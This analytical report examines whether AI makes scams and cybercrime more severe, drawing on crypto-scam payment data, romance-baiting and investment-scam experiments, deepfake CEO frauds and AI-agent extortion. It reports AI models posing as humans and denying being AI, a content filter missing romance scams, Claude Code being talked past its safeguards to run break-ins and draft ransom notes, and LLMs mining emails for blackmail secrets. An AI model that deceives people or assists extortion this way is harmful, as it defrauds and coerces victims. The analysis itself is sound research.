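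Chainalysis instead describes the result as an increase in severity. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), the company's head of cyber threat intelligence presented the figures to a US Senate committee under the heading "AI and professional scamming tools increase scam severity". Burns Koven uses "severe" to mean that a scam takes in more dollars per day, not that each victim loses more. She attributes the extra transfers to scammers managing more victims at once, and treats the extra dollars as a sign that AI also makes the larger scams more persuasive. But the extra transfers account for nearly all the extra dollars. AI may well have raised the success rate by persuading more people to pay, but these figures don't show that it persuaded them to pay more each time.

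The division is flawed, however, because it combines a median revenue figure with a mean transfer figure. When a few scams are enormous, the median is far below the mean, so $138 and $133 are not true average payments. Chainalysis puts the average payment across all crypto scams in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times as much. The close match between the two groups could be a coincidence.

A second calculation avoids that flaw by using only means. AI-linked scams had 4.5 times the revenue per operation and nine times as many transfers per day. If both groups had been running for equally long, the AI-linked scams would have taken about half as much per transfer. If the AI-linked scams had been running for half as long, which is possible because the tools are new, the amounts would be about equal, and only an even shorter run would mean they took more per transfer. This calculation is also rough,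 because it treats each group as one average scam, but neither calculation indicates that AI-linked scams receive much larger payments.

The number of payments also differs from the number of victims, because a person caught in a long scam pays repeatedly. FBI figures collected in *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026* (Stone, 2026) average about $117,000 per complaint about crypto investment fraud in 2025. Nine times as many transfers could therefore mean nine times as many victims, or the same number of victims who each pay nine times as often, which would be a large increase in severity. More payments per victim are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because victims run out of money, but they could explain part of it. Chainalysis takes the extra transfers as a sign that gangs reach more victims, but its comparison doesn't count victims.

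### Whether AI made these operations bigger

A selection effect could produce all these gaps. Chainalysis found that 76% of the AI-linked scams were high in both daily revenue and daily transfers, but this may be because large gangs are the ones that buy AI tools. In the same analysis, scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake websites, were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Some kits probably cost less than $500. Professional gangs, rather than amateurs, are probably the ones buying kits, since a $500 kit is unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 688. A selection effect large enough to explain that gap could easily explain a ninefold one.

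Chainalysis's method of identifying AI users may widen the gap further, because a gang that makes more payments gives investigators more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor. Suppose two gangs use the same AI tools, and each outgoing payment has a 1% chance of revealing the link. A gang that makes 100 payments has a 63% chance of being placed in the AI-linked group, compared with about 10% for a gang that makes ten. Large gangs would then be overrepresented in that group even if every gang used AI.

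Another bias could hide part of any benefit from AI, because the comparison group also contains AI users. Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where it can't see them. For example, all 34 insiders used ChatGPT accounts, which would not show up as payments to Chinese vendors. Jakobson's *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* reports that in May 2025 Chainalysis estimated that 60% of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who used AI. If AI use is that common, the January comparison mostly separates gangs that visibly buy specialist tools from gangs that don't.

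CryptoSlate's *Crypto scammers net over $9B in 2024 as AI supercharges fraud* reports that payments to AI vendors on Huione Guarantee, a black-market platform, rose sharply a few days before large pig-butchering scams received money. This timing gives some support to the idea that the tools increase revenue. But a gang about to collect from many victims would also buy whatever it needed beforehand, and a few days is too short for a new tool to have built the trust behind those payments. CryptoSlate interprets the purchases as gangs reinvesting earlier profits, which would mean the buyers were already successful.

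Chainalysis also sells products to fight scams, and in the same testimony Burns Koven asked Congress to have regulators encourage fraud-prevention technologies such as the company's Alterya. This commercial interest is a reason to check what "severe" and "effective" refer to each time they appear, but not to reject the payment data, which support a more modest conclusion than the company's.

### The jump in the average scam payment

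Chainalysis also reported that the average payment to a crypto scam rose 253%, from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. This suggests greater severity, but the figure covers all crypto scams, whether or not they used AI. Investment Executive attributes part of the rise to AI, and quotes Chainalysis as saying that the rise indicates "more sophisticated targeting and victim profiling".

If payments to AI-linked scams are about the same size as payments to other scams, the spread of AI-linked scams can't explain the rise in the average payment, because it would add payments without changing the average. But the number of payments seems to have fallen. Chainalysis puts total scam revenue at $12 billion for 2024 and at least $14 billion for 2025. Dividing by the average payment gives about 15 million payments in 2024 and 5 million in 2025, or 6 million if the 2025 total reaches the $17 billion that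 the company expects. If those figures are comparable, the main change was that millions of small payments disappeared.

The 2024 and 2025 figures may not be comparable. Chainalysis raised its 2024 total from an initial $9.9 billion as it identified more addresses, and its 2025 figures are a first count. If addresses that collect small sums take longer to find, the 2025 average is too high and will come down. Thomson Reuters points out that tracing companies count only what they can prove on the blockchain.

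A change in the mix of scams could also raise the average payment. If mass scams bring in $500 per payment and long scams $5,000, the average rises from about $780 to about $2,750 when long scams grow from 6% to half of all payments. Even such a drastic shift can't be the whole explanation, because payments in impersonation scams alone rose by more than 600%. But impersonation is a broad category. It includes text messages about unpaid road tolls as well as a case in which, according to prosecutors in Brooklyn, scammers posed as staff of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and took nearly $16 million. Stolen data can greatly increase the amount taken from each victim without any help from AI. The scammers in the Coinbase case had customer data obtained through bribery, so they already knew who held an account.

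### AI and human conversation partners

Gressel and colleagues simulated the conversation stage of a romance-baiting scam to test whether AI builds trust better than people do. They recruited volunteers mainly from a university community and told them the study was about forming relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers thought both were human.

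The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries and other support. It followed a daily plan based on scammers' manuals, split its messages into short bursts, added typos, delayed its replies and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partners on the combined trust score, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). About ten of the 22 (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human partners' request. The same volunteers dealt with both, so the strength of this result depends on how many complied with both. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if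 nobody complied with both.

The two requests also differed, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may simply have wanted more. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training rather than a scammer's months of practice, so Gressel and colleagues warn that real scammers would probably do better. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) omits this warning when it cites the result as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators.

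Part of the AI's advantage may have come from attention rather than skill. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and some described it as a good listener. Software can give each victim more time than a scam worker with dozens of chats can, which would help a gang handle more people and lose fewer of them.

A larger study supports the finding about trust, though not the one about compliance. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 492 participants for *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026). In emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, provided they believed the AI was human. Scammers can easily meet that condition. When Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, none admitted to being an AI in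 repeated tests.

Content filters did not stop the conversations either. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged about 98% of simulated tax-scam chats but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting ones, because weeks of friendly talk contain little that looks harmful. Guardrails therefore do little to limit how many romance-baiting conversations a gang can hold.

### Investment offers improved with AI

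An experiment in Canada measured how much money people put into scams, a closer measure of severity than whether they install an app. The Ontario Securities Commission, a financial regulator, ran it with a consultancy, and the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) describes it in full. The researchers gave 2,010 Canadians a simulated $10,000 each and showed them six social media posts, three offering legitimate investments and three promoting scams. Some people saw conventional scams, and others saw versions improved with cheap AI tools. Everyone had to invest the full amount, and part of their real pay depended on the results.

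People put 9 percentage points more of their money into the AI-enhanced scams. The full report calls this a "2% increase", while the regulator's summary, OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, gives 22%. The 22% figure must be right, because 9 points would be a 2% increase only if the starting share were 450%, which is impossible. A 22% increase means the share rose from about 41% to about 50%, or from $4,100 to $5,000 per person.

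Anyone who spread the money evenly over the six posts would also have put 50% into the scams, so people were somewhat wary of the conventional scams but not of the AI versions. AI removed the grammar and formatting mistakes in the conventional scams. But the researchers also turned one scam into an offer of AI-driven trading and another into a video with a supposed expert, so part of the effect may come from what the posts offered or how they looked.

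The $900 difference is an average over everyone in the group, including people who put nothing into the scams. More people may have fallen for at least one scam, those who did may have invested more, or both. Because the $10,000 was play money and people had to spend all of it, the experiment could not show whether AI would get someone to empty a savings account.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project at Google DeepMind, tested persuasion in conversation. Its nine studies used Gemini 3 Pro, involved 10,101 people and covered finance, health and public policy. Some people chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering their decision, and others read one-sided information cards. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, although the results varied by subject and country. A model that used manipulative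 tactics more often was not consistently more successful. Because the studies compared the model with cards, they can't show whether AI gets more money out of people than a human scammer does.

### Whether greater trust means more victims or larger losses

In a long scam, greater trust could raise the success rate, the loss per victim, or both. Suppose a gang befriends 1,000 people and 50 of them pay. Half stop after losing $5,000 and half lose their entire savings of $100,000, so the average loss is $52,500. If greater trust persuades 80 people to pay and they split in the same way, total losses rise by 60% but severity does not change. If 50 people still pay but three-quarters of them lose all their savings, the average loss rises to $76,250.

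The evidence is better for the first effect. Agreeing to install an app resembles joining a fake trading platform, so the results of Gressel and colleagues, though limited, concern the success rate. How much a victim then pays depends on the senior staff who take over, the fake profits, and how much the victim has or can borrow. More trust can't increase the loss of someone who would have lost everything anyway, but a patient, attentive chatbot might well keep some people paying who would otherwise have become suspicious after a deposit or two.

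The additional victims might also lower the average loss per victim. People who pay only because the conversation was unusually convincing are presumably more cautious than those who would have paid anyway, and may stop paying sooner. AI could then increase the losses of the most trusting victims while the average stayed the same or fell.

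## Cloned voices and faked video calls

A fraudster who can pass for the victim's boss or daughter uses trust that already exists and may need only one call, while romance scammers spend weeks earning a stranger's trust. Deepfake impersonation also accounts for some of the largest single losses blamed on AI, so if AI makes individual crimes more severe, we should see it in these cases.

### The Arup case

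In January 2024, fraudsters took HK$200 million, or $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024), from Arup, a London-based engineering firm. The fraud began in mid-January, when a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to police statements in the South China Morning Post. The employee suspected phishing.

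He then joined a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Police said the fraudsters had made the imitations from past video conferences, Construction Management reported. The call ended his doubts, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week.

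He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office. Hong Kong police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), after the money had gone. Arup said in a statement quoted by Dezeen that the fraud had not affected its financial stability and that nobody had got into its internal systems.

The deepfake changed one step, the employee's decision to believe the request. The first message reached him without a deepfake and nearly failed, and the transfers that followed were ordinary bank payments. In the loss formula, the video call affected the success rate, because it turned a failing attempt into an incident. But this employee could send $25 million, and more successful frauds against people like him would change the mix of victims and raise the average loss across all frauds.

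The video call may also have increased the loss directly, since seeing several familiar colleagues could plausibly keep someone convinced for longer than an email would. The average transfer was about $1.7 million, so if the employee had become suspicious after the first one, Arup would have lost roughly a fifteenth as much. Nobody knows how much he would have paid without the call.

### Smaller losses and failed attempts

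The first widely reported voice-cloning fraud was much smaller. In 2019 a caller imitated the chief executive of a German company and got its British energy subsidiary to pay $243,000, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). The caller later asked for a second payment, but the subsidiary's manager refused because the promised reimbursement for the first was overdue and the call came from an Austrian number. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI software.

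The same survey lists a 2020 case in which a branch manager in Hong Kong made 17 transfers worth $35 million after hearing a director's cloned voice and reading forged emails. The $35 million was more than Arup lost four years later, although voice cloning had improved greatly by then.

A finance director at a multinational company in Singapore lost $499,000 to fraudsters in March 2025 and later got it back. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, followed two days later by a video conference about a supposed restructuring. The director saw deepfakes of the chief executive and other managers on the call, then took instructions from someone posing as a lawyer. The next day the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, which made him suspicious,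 according to People Matters' *Beware! Global firm almost lost $500K to deepfake AI scam*. He contacted his bank, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and withheld the money within a day.

Two well-known attempts in 2024 made no money. Fraudsters invited the head of an agency at the advertising group WPP to a video meeting that used a cloned voice and footage of executives, but the target was not fooled. At Ferrari, an executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. When the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

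### The largest cases of 2026

The largest known deepfake fraud by amount sent targeted Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. Fideuram sent €95 million ($108 million) abroad in February 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two people familiar with the case, who said that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, and then a call in which AI replicated the voice of a senior lawyer.

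*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives more detail from a Milan court's seizure decree. The message came from a number the chairman didn't recognise, but its tone and references seemed familiar. It described an urgent, secret takeover of a foreign bank. The false lawyer then sent a power of attorney and 11 payment instructions on his firm's headed paper. Meanwhile, someone posing as Fideuram's own chief executive told the head of finance to expect a confidential request from the chairman, so when the request came, it looked like confirmation.

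The cloned voice was one part of a deception that also used text messages and forged documents, which criminals can produce without AI. The voice may have been decisive, as the video call was at Arup, but the published facts don't show whether it was.

On the third day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram got back the €42.6 million it had sent to Hong Kong, and the Portuguese bank blocked another €13.1 million. Williams puts the missing sum at about €39.5 million, while Reuters' sources put it at €36 million. In a similar Singapore fraud, criminals posed as a company's chairman. The company sent about $36 million before its chief executive checked with the real chairman, and authorities then seized or froze nearly $21 million of it, according to Fintech News Singapore. For very large frauds, the amount sent can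 be more than twice the final loss.

A criminal case in New York has a larger total but smaller individual losses. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people over frauds worth $129 million. Press reports call the "super intelligence" AI. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that between July 2024 and February 2026 the three allegedly imitated chief executives in calls to employees, then posed as lawyers working on the same confidential deal. They are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

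ABC News lists six of the losses, which range from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the group defrauded about 24 companies in 20 months. The $129 million would then consist of many medium-sized losses, at organisations such as regional hospital systems and a pet food company.

Another 2026 case used a deepfake of Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. According to The Star's *Victim loses at least S$4.9mil in scam involving deepfakes* (2026), the victim received a letter of guarantee with Wong's apparent signature, promising that the government would repay him within 15 business days. After a Zoom call with the fake prime minister and other supposed officials, he sent at least S$4.9 million, a little under US$4 million. He learned that it was a scam when he contacted one of the real officials.

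Five of these cases have a known number of payments:

| | What the fraudsters faked | Amount sent | Payments | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Voice | $243,000 | 1 | $243,000 |
| Hong Kong branch manager, 2020 | Voice, emails | $35 million | 17 | $2.1 million |
| Arup, 2024 | Video call, message | $25.6 million | 15 | $1.7 million |
| Singapore finance director, 2025 | Video call, messages | $499,000 | 1 | $499,000 |
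| Fideuram, 2026 | Voice, messages, documents | $108 million | 11 | $9.8 million |

The size of each payment depends largely on how much money the victim's employer has and how much the victim is authorized to send. The number of payments depends on how long the deception lasts. In both small cases, the victim became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for a second payment. If deepfakes increase severity, they probably do it by delaying that suspicion. They don't always delay it, though. The Singapore director saw a whole panel of fake colleagues and still had doubts a day later.

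### Frauds of the same size without AI

Criminals were stealing sums like these before voice cloning was practical. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, posed as a hardware supplier and got Google and Facebook to pay roughly $120 million on fake invoices, about $99 million of it from Facebook. In January 2016, FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, announced it had lost about €50 million after someone posing as its chief executive emailed to request money for a secret acquisition. The same month, Crelan, a Belgian bank, disclosed a fraud of more than €70 million.

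Fraudsters faked even video calls before deepfakes. In the mid-2010s, a gang impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. On some video calls, one of the fraudsters wore a silicone mask of Le Drian. The gang took more than €50 million from a few victims, far more than the deepfake of Singapore's prime minister brought in.

Fideuram sent slightly more than Facebook did, but after inflation Facebook's payments were larger. Fideuram's final loss of €36 million to €39.5 million is also well below Crelan's. These few cases give no clear sign that deepfakes have raised the maximum that criminals can steal in one fraud. That maximum depends on how much money a company has, how much its staff can send without further approval and how quickly a bank notices, and a better imitation of the boss changes none of these directly. Fideuram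 did send its €95 million much faster, in three days, while Google and Facebook made their payments over about two years.

Even a new record would be weak evidence of greater severity, because with heavy-tailed losses a larger number of incidents tends to produce a larger record. With α at 0.65, doubling the number of incidents makes the typical largest loss 2.9 times as big, even if each crime is no worse than before. (That value of α is for cyber losses in general, and payment fraud may have a thinner tail.)

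Deepfakes may instead let more criminals attempt large frauds. Imitating a particular executive on the phone used to require a gifted impostor who spoke the right language. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) note in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that one company offers instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Some victims in the New York case are medium-sized organisations, the sort of target that cheaper imitation should make practical.

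But that case doesn't show that such losses require AI. Fintech News Singapore also reports that a commodity trading firm sent $6.6 million to a fraudulent account after an email from a fake supplier, more than the $5.3 million average in New York. The suspects also don't look like newcomers. ABC News reports that one of the three has a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud.

The only suspect identified in the Fideuram decree has the same name as a man sentenced by a US court in 2018. That man belonged to a ring that posed as executives, invented secret takeovers and made just over $1 million in total. Nobody has established that they are the same person. If they are, the case would allow a rare comparison of one fraudster's crimes before and after voice cloning, though the larger sum in the Fideuram case could still be due to the choice of a bank as the target. So far, the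 known cases look more like experienced fraudsters adding AI to an old scam than beginners gaining a new ability.

### Why famous cases mislead

Companies have little reason to publicise failed deepfake attempts, and newspapers rarely cover small losses, so the public record can't show what share of attempts succeed or what a typical one costs.

Selective press coverage can make the average deepfake fraud look much more costly than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 deepfake frauds occur in a year, of which ten cost $20 million each and 990 cost $50,000 each. The average loss is about $250,000. If the press reports all the large cases but only one in a hundred small ones, readers see about 20 cases with an average loss of about $10 million, 40 times the true figure.

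Some large cases also stay hidden for months. Hong Kong police described the Arup fraud in February 2024 without naming the company, which identified itself as the victim in May. Fideuram's chairman resigned in March 2026 for what he called personal reasons, and the fraud became public only in September. Other companies may have lost as much without disclosing it.

The role of AI may also be exaggerated. An employee who says the caller sounded exactly like the boss looks less careless than one who sent millions because of a text message. Without a recording, outsiders can't tell whether the voice was cloned, a skilled impostor imitated it, or a frightened employee on a bad phone line mistook someone else's voice for the boss's.

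The famous frauds without AI are just as unrepresentative, since people remember them for their size, so it is reasonable to compare the largest deepfake losses with the largest ordinary ones. If we instead compared famous deepfake cases with the average business email compromise, which we can estimate from complaint statistics, deepfakes would look far more costly than they are.

### Calls in a relative's voice

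Fraudsters also clone the voices of ordinary people to call their families. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, describe callers who imitate a grandchild and invent a legal or medical emergency. In focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over, they found that older people often rely on relatives and other trusted people to help them spot scams. Fraudsters can exploit this reliance with a cloned voice, because the trusted person seems to be the one asking for money.

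In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a call in that voice that seemed to come from the first person's number. The calls were highly persuasive, and participants thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency. With only 14 people, the study was too small to produce a useful success rate. It also combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, so it doesn't show how much the voice contributed.

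A call like this is a targeted attack in Herley's sense. The criminal needs a voice sample, a relative's phone number and some idea of how the two people are connected, and must find all three again for the next family. A fake recording of a famous person can be sent to many people because they all know the voice. Before the 2024 primary election in New Hampshire, a magician received $150 for making a recording in President Biden's voice, which then went to an estimated tens of thousands of voters.

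If AI makes the research and the imitation easy enough, the additional victims will mostly be families with modest savings, who lose far less than companies do.

### Whether listeners recognise a clone

Two large experiments tested whether people mistake a clone for the person it imitates. Barrington and colleagues (2025) played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They used recordings and clones of 220 people and didn't tell the listeners that some voices might be artificial. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 similar judgments from 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 public figures. The table gives the share of "same person" answers, as medians across listeners for the 2025 study and averages across pairs for the 2026 study.

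| | 304 listeners, 2025 | 1,290 listeners, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh report that listeners took a clone and its real speaker for different people in 41% of responses, so clones fooled them less often than in the earlier study. But these listeners also failed to match two genuine recordings of the same person 31% of the time, probably because the recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, whereas the earlier study recorded each speaker with the same web tool. The two results agree quite well once clones are compared with real recordings, since clones passed 83% as often as real recordings in the first study and about 86% as often in the second.

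Suspecting that a voice might be fake helps only a little. When Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-made, the listeners recognised 61% of the clones but also called about a third of the real voices fake. Someone who judged phone calls this way would often hang up on a real relative or manager.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with the opening lines of scam calls. The 22 participants were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, so the result may depend on those voices. Neither artificial voice imitated a real person.

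Training people to listen more carefully may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not make listeners better at identifying those voices. After the false prime minister case, the Singapore Police Force (2026) advised people to look for signs of manipulation even in calls that seem live, and to ask whether the request itself is unusual, which doesn't require recognizing a fake voice.

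These experiments mostly tested people who didn't know the speaker. Even when the speaker was a public figure, Tang and Groh's listeners failed to name the person in 78% of trials. People who know a voice well seem harder to fool. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated real and cloned recordings of themselves and a friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Those who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the real recordings or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy.

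For *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people who had been through deepfake scams and found that they more readily believed impersonations of people they knew only moderately well. Seven interviews are weak evidence, but the finding suggests that clones are better suited to imitating a distant manager or an outside lawyer than a daughter. A manager or lawyer can also plausibly ask for a large transfer. Voice cloning might therefore raise the success rate more in corporate fraud, where losses per incident are already large, than in family scams.

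### Automated scam calls

A person or a program still has to hold the conversation in a cloned voice. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo and colleagues tested full automation of phishing by phone, or "vishing". They connected a version of GPT-4 to speech software and had it play generic characters rather than clones of people the participants knew. The system called 240 paid volunteers playing secretaries at an invented company. Each took three calls, one of which was an attempt to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct number.

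The system obtained the information from 124 of the 240 volunteers (52%). Warnings made a large difference. Of the 60 volunteers told only to behave professionally, 46 gave the information away. Another 60 watched a video saying that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone and that staff had to protect its information, and 20 gave it away. Longer calls were slightly less successful, perhaps because people had more time to notice something odd.

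Real success rates are probably much lower. The secrets were invented, so the volunteers had nothing to lose, and they had agreed to play someone whose job was to help callers. Giving away a password, like clicking a link in a phishing email, is also only a first step towards a loss. Because no human callers took part, the experiment can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a person.

Automated calls also predate language models. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a 2019 paper by Tu, Doupé and colleagues, reported ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university who had no warning. Bhatti and colleagues cite that study as evidence that people often go along with a scam call even when they say they are suspicious. With a language model, an automated caller can answer questions and adapt to the person on the line, which previously required a human for each call.

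In family scams, AI mainly increases the number of attempts. A gang that no longer needs a person for every call can try many more households, but each success still brings in only what a family can raise at short notice. In a widely reported 2025 case, a Florida woman paid $15,000 after a call in what she believed was her daughter's voice. It would take about 1,700 losses of that size to match Arup's, and someone would have to collect the money each time.

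## Extortion and break-ins carried out with AI agents

An AI agent can do most of the steps of a break-in. In data extortion, criminals copy an organisation's files and threaten to publish them unless it pays. Ransomware gangs encrypt the files so that the owner can't use them, and many gangs now do both. It used to take several people to find a way in, search the network, judge what the data was worth and negotiate. If an agent takes over much of that work, each criminal can attack more victims. The agent might also find more damaging material in each victim's files, which would raise the ransom.

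### The campaign against 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic writes "potentially affecting", so some of the break-ins may have failed. The criminal told the agent that the work was authorised security testing. The agent then searched for vulnerable organisations, helped to break in, chose which data to copy and sorted it by what it might be worth. The criminal relied on the threat of publishing the data instead of encrypting it.

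The agent also read stolen financial records to estimate what each organisation could pay, and it wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures and threatened trouble with its industry's regulators. The notes asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though the same report elsewhere describes demands "occasionally exceeding $500,000". For each victim, the agent drew up other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals who appeared in it.

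Anthropic published the ransom demands but did not report any payments. If the victims had paid all seventeen demands in full, the criminal would have made roughly $1.3 million to $8.5 million, based on the stated range. The victims may have lost more than they paid, since an organisation has to investigate a break-in and warn the people whose data it holds even if it refuses the ransom.

### One operator doing a team's work

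OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person can now run a campaign like this, which would once have needed a team of skilled people. Nobody has measured how long the same criminal would have needed without the agent, but getting into 17 networks in a month and reading through the data on them is a great deal of work for one person.

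There is less reason to think that each victim faced a larger demand than an ordinary gang would have made. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, put the average ransomware demand against its clients at $1.1 million in 2024, more than twice the top of the range in Anthropic's case. The comparison is rough, because Coalition's clients are a different set of organisations and a gang that also encrypts files can ask for more. Ransomware gangs were also looking up victims' revenue to set ransoms before language models could do it for them. Claude may have picked better amounts than a person would have, but we would need to know what the victims paid to judge that.

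Cheaper labour also makes smaller organisations worth attacking. If a five-person gang finds two paying victims a month and each member wants $10,000 a month, each victim must pay $25,000. One person with an AI agent who finds the same number of paying victims needs only $5,000 from each, which many small charities and clinics could pay. The average ransom could therefore fall while more organisations get attacked.

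The agent's other plans are a better argument that AI makes crimes more severe. A criminal who extorts a charity, sells its data and then blackmails 20 of its donors does more harm with one break-in than a criminal who stops at the first ransom. That is one severe crime if we count break-ins, but 21 incidents, most of them small, if we count victims, as the loss formula does. Anthropic reports that the agent proposed such plans, but not that the criminal carried them out.

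### What other criminals used AI for

Few of the other attackers Anthropic has studied handed over so much of the work to AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, as the 2025 extortionist did.

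Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This is limited evidence of growing severity because the score doesn't measure losses. It adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed and what the impact was or could have been, so someone who has built working malware can score high before harming anyone. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise.

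In the analysis, users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. In the second half of the period, more people of low and medium skill used Claude for live operations as well as for preparation. If that is typical, AI is increasing the number of people who can attempt a break-in.

The account with the highest score belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators used Claude Code to run most stages of break-ins at government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Spying doesn't involve ransoms, so the case isn't evidence of whether AI raises them. The campaign used about 30 known techniques, no more than many medium-risk users did. It stood out because the agent combined those techniques with little supervision.

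By the summer of 2026, criminals could get this kind of automation ready-made. An FBI alert from November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes ARTEX, an AI-driven security-testing program that various attackers had misused since at least August. According to the alert, it lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once, and some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one set of attacks, criminals after money took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected accounts, though many of the attempts may have failed. The number of people whose data was taken doesn't show how much anyone lost, because stolen records have no fixed price.

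### Extortion tailored to each victim

Carlini and colleagues had argued in May 2025 that AI would make this sort of tailoring profitable. They describe the value of an attack to a criminal with a simple formula:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Because the last term was large, a criminal without a rich target in mind needed many victims and had no time to study each one. That is why ransomware attackers encrypt everything and demand money. Nearly everyone wants their files back, but people with backups can refuse, and others would pay more to protect something other than their files. A language model could read each victim's messages, look at their photos and choose a threat to suit that person.

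This argument covers both the number of incidents and their size. A criminal who can choose between a ransom for the files and blackmail over their contents will take whichever pays more, so the takings from a given victim should rise. Some people who would have ignored a generic demand would also pay, which adds to the number of incidents. But Carlini and colleagues thought that the models of the time would do little for skilled groups that steal millions from a single victim, because human experts were still better at finding and exploiting flaws.

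Their main test used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet everything that each employee had sent or received, it identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Cheaper models searched the emails for passwords and found more than 600, and over 95% of what they flagged was correct. Conventional scanning software found about 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct.

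The difficulty was cost. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so the extra passwords were worth finding only if each would bring in more than about 40 cents. Finding the affair cost several thousand dollars, because only the more expensive model could do it reliably. If it cost $3,000, a criminal would pay $20 per mailbox and find one such secret in every 150 mailboxes. To break even, the criminal would need an average of $3,000 per secret, or $15,000 from each person who paid if only one in five gave in to blackmail.

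Such costs can fall quickly. Carlini and colleagues point out that a small OpenAI model found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall in the cost of reading whole mailboxes would cut the $15,000 to $150, which many people could pay.

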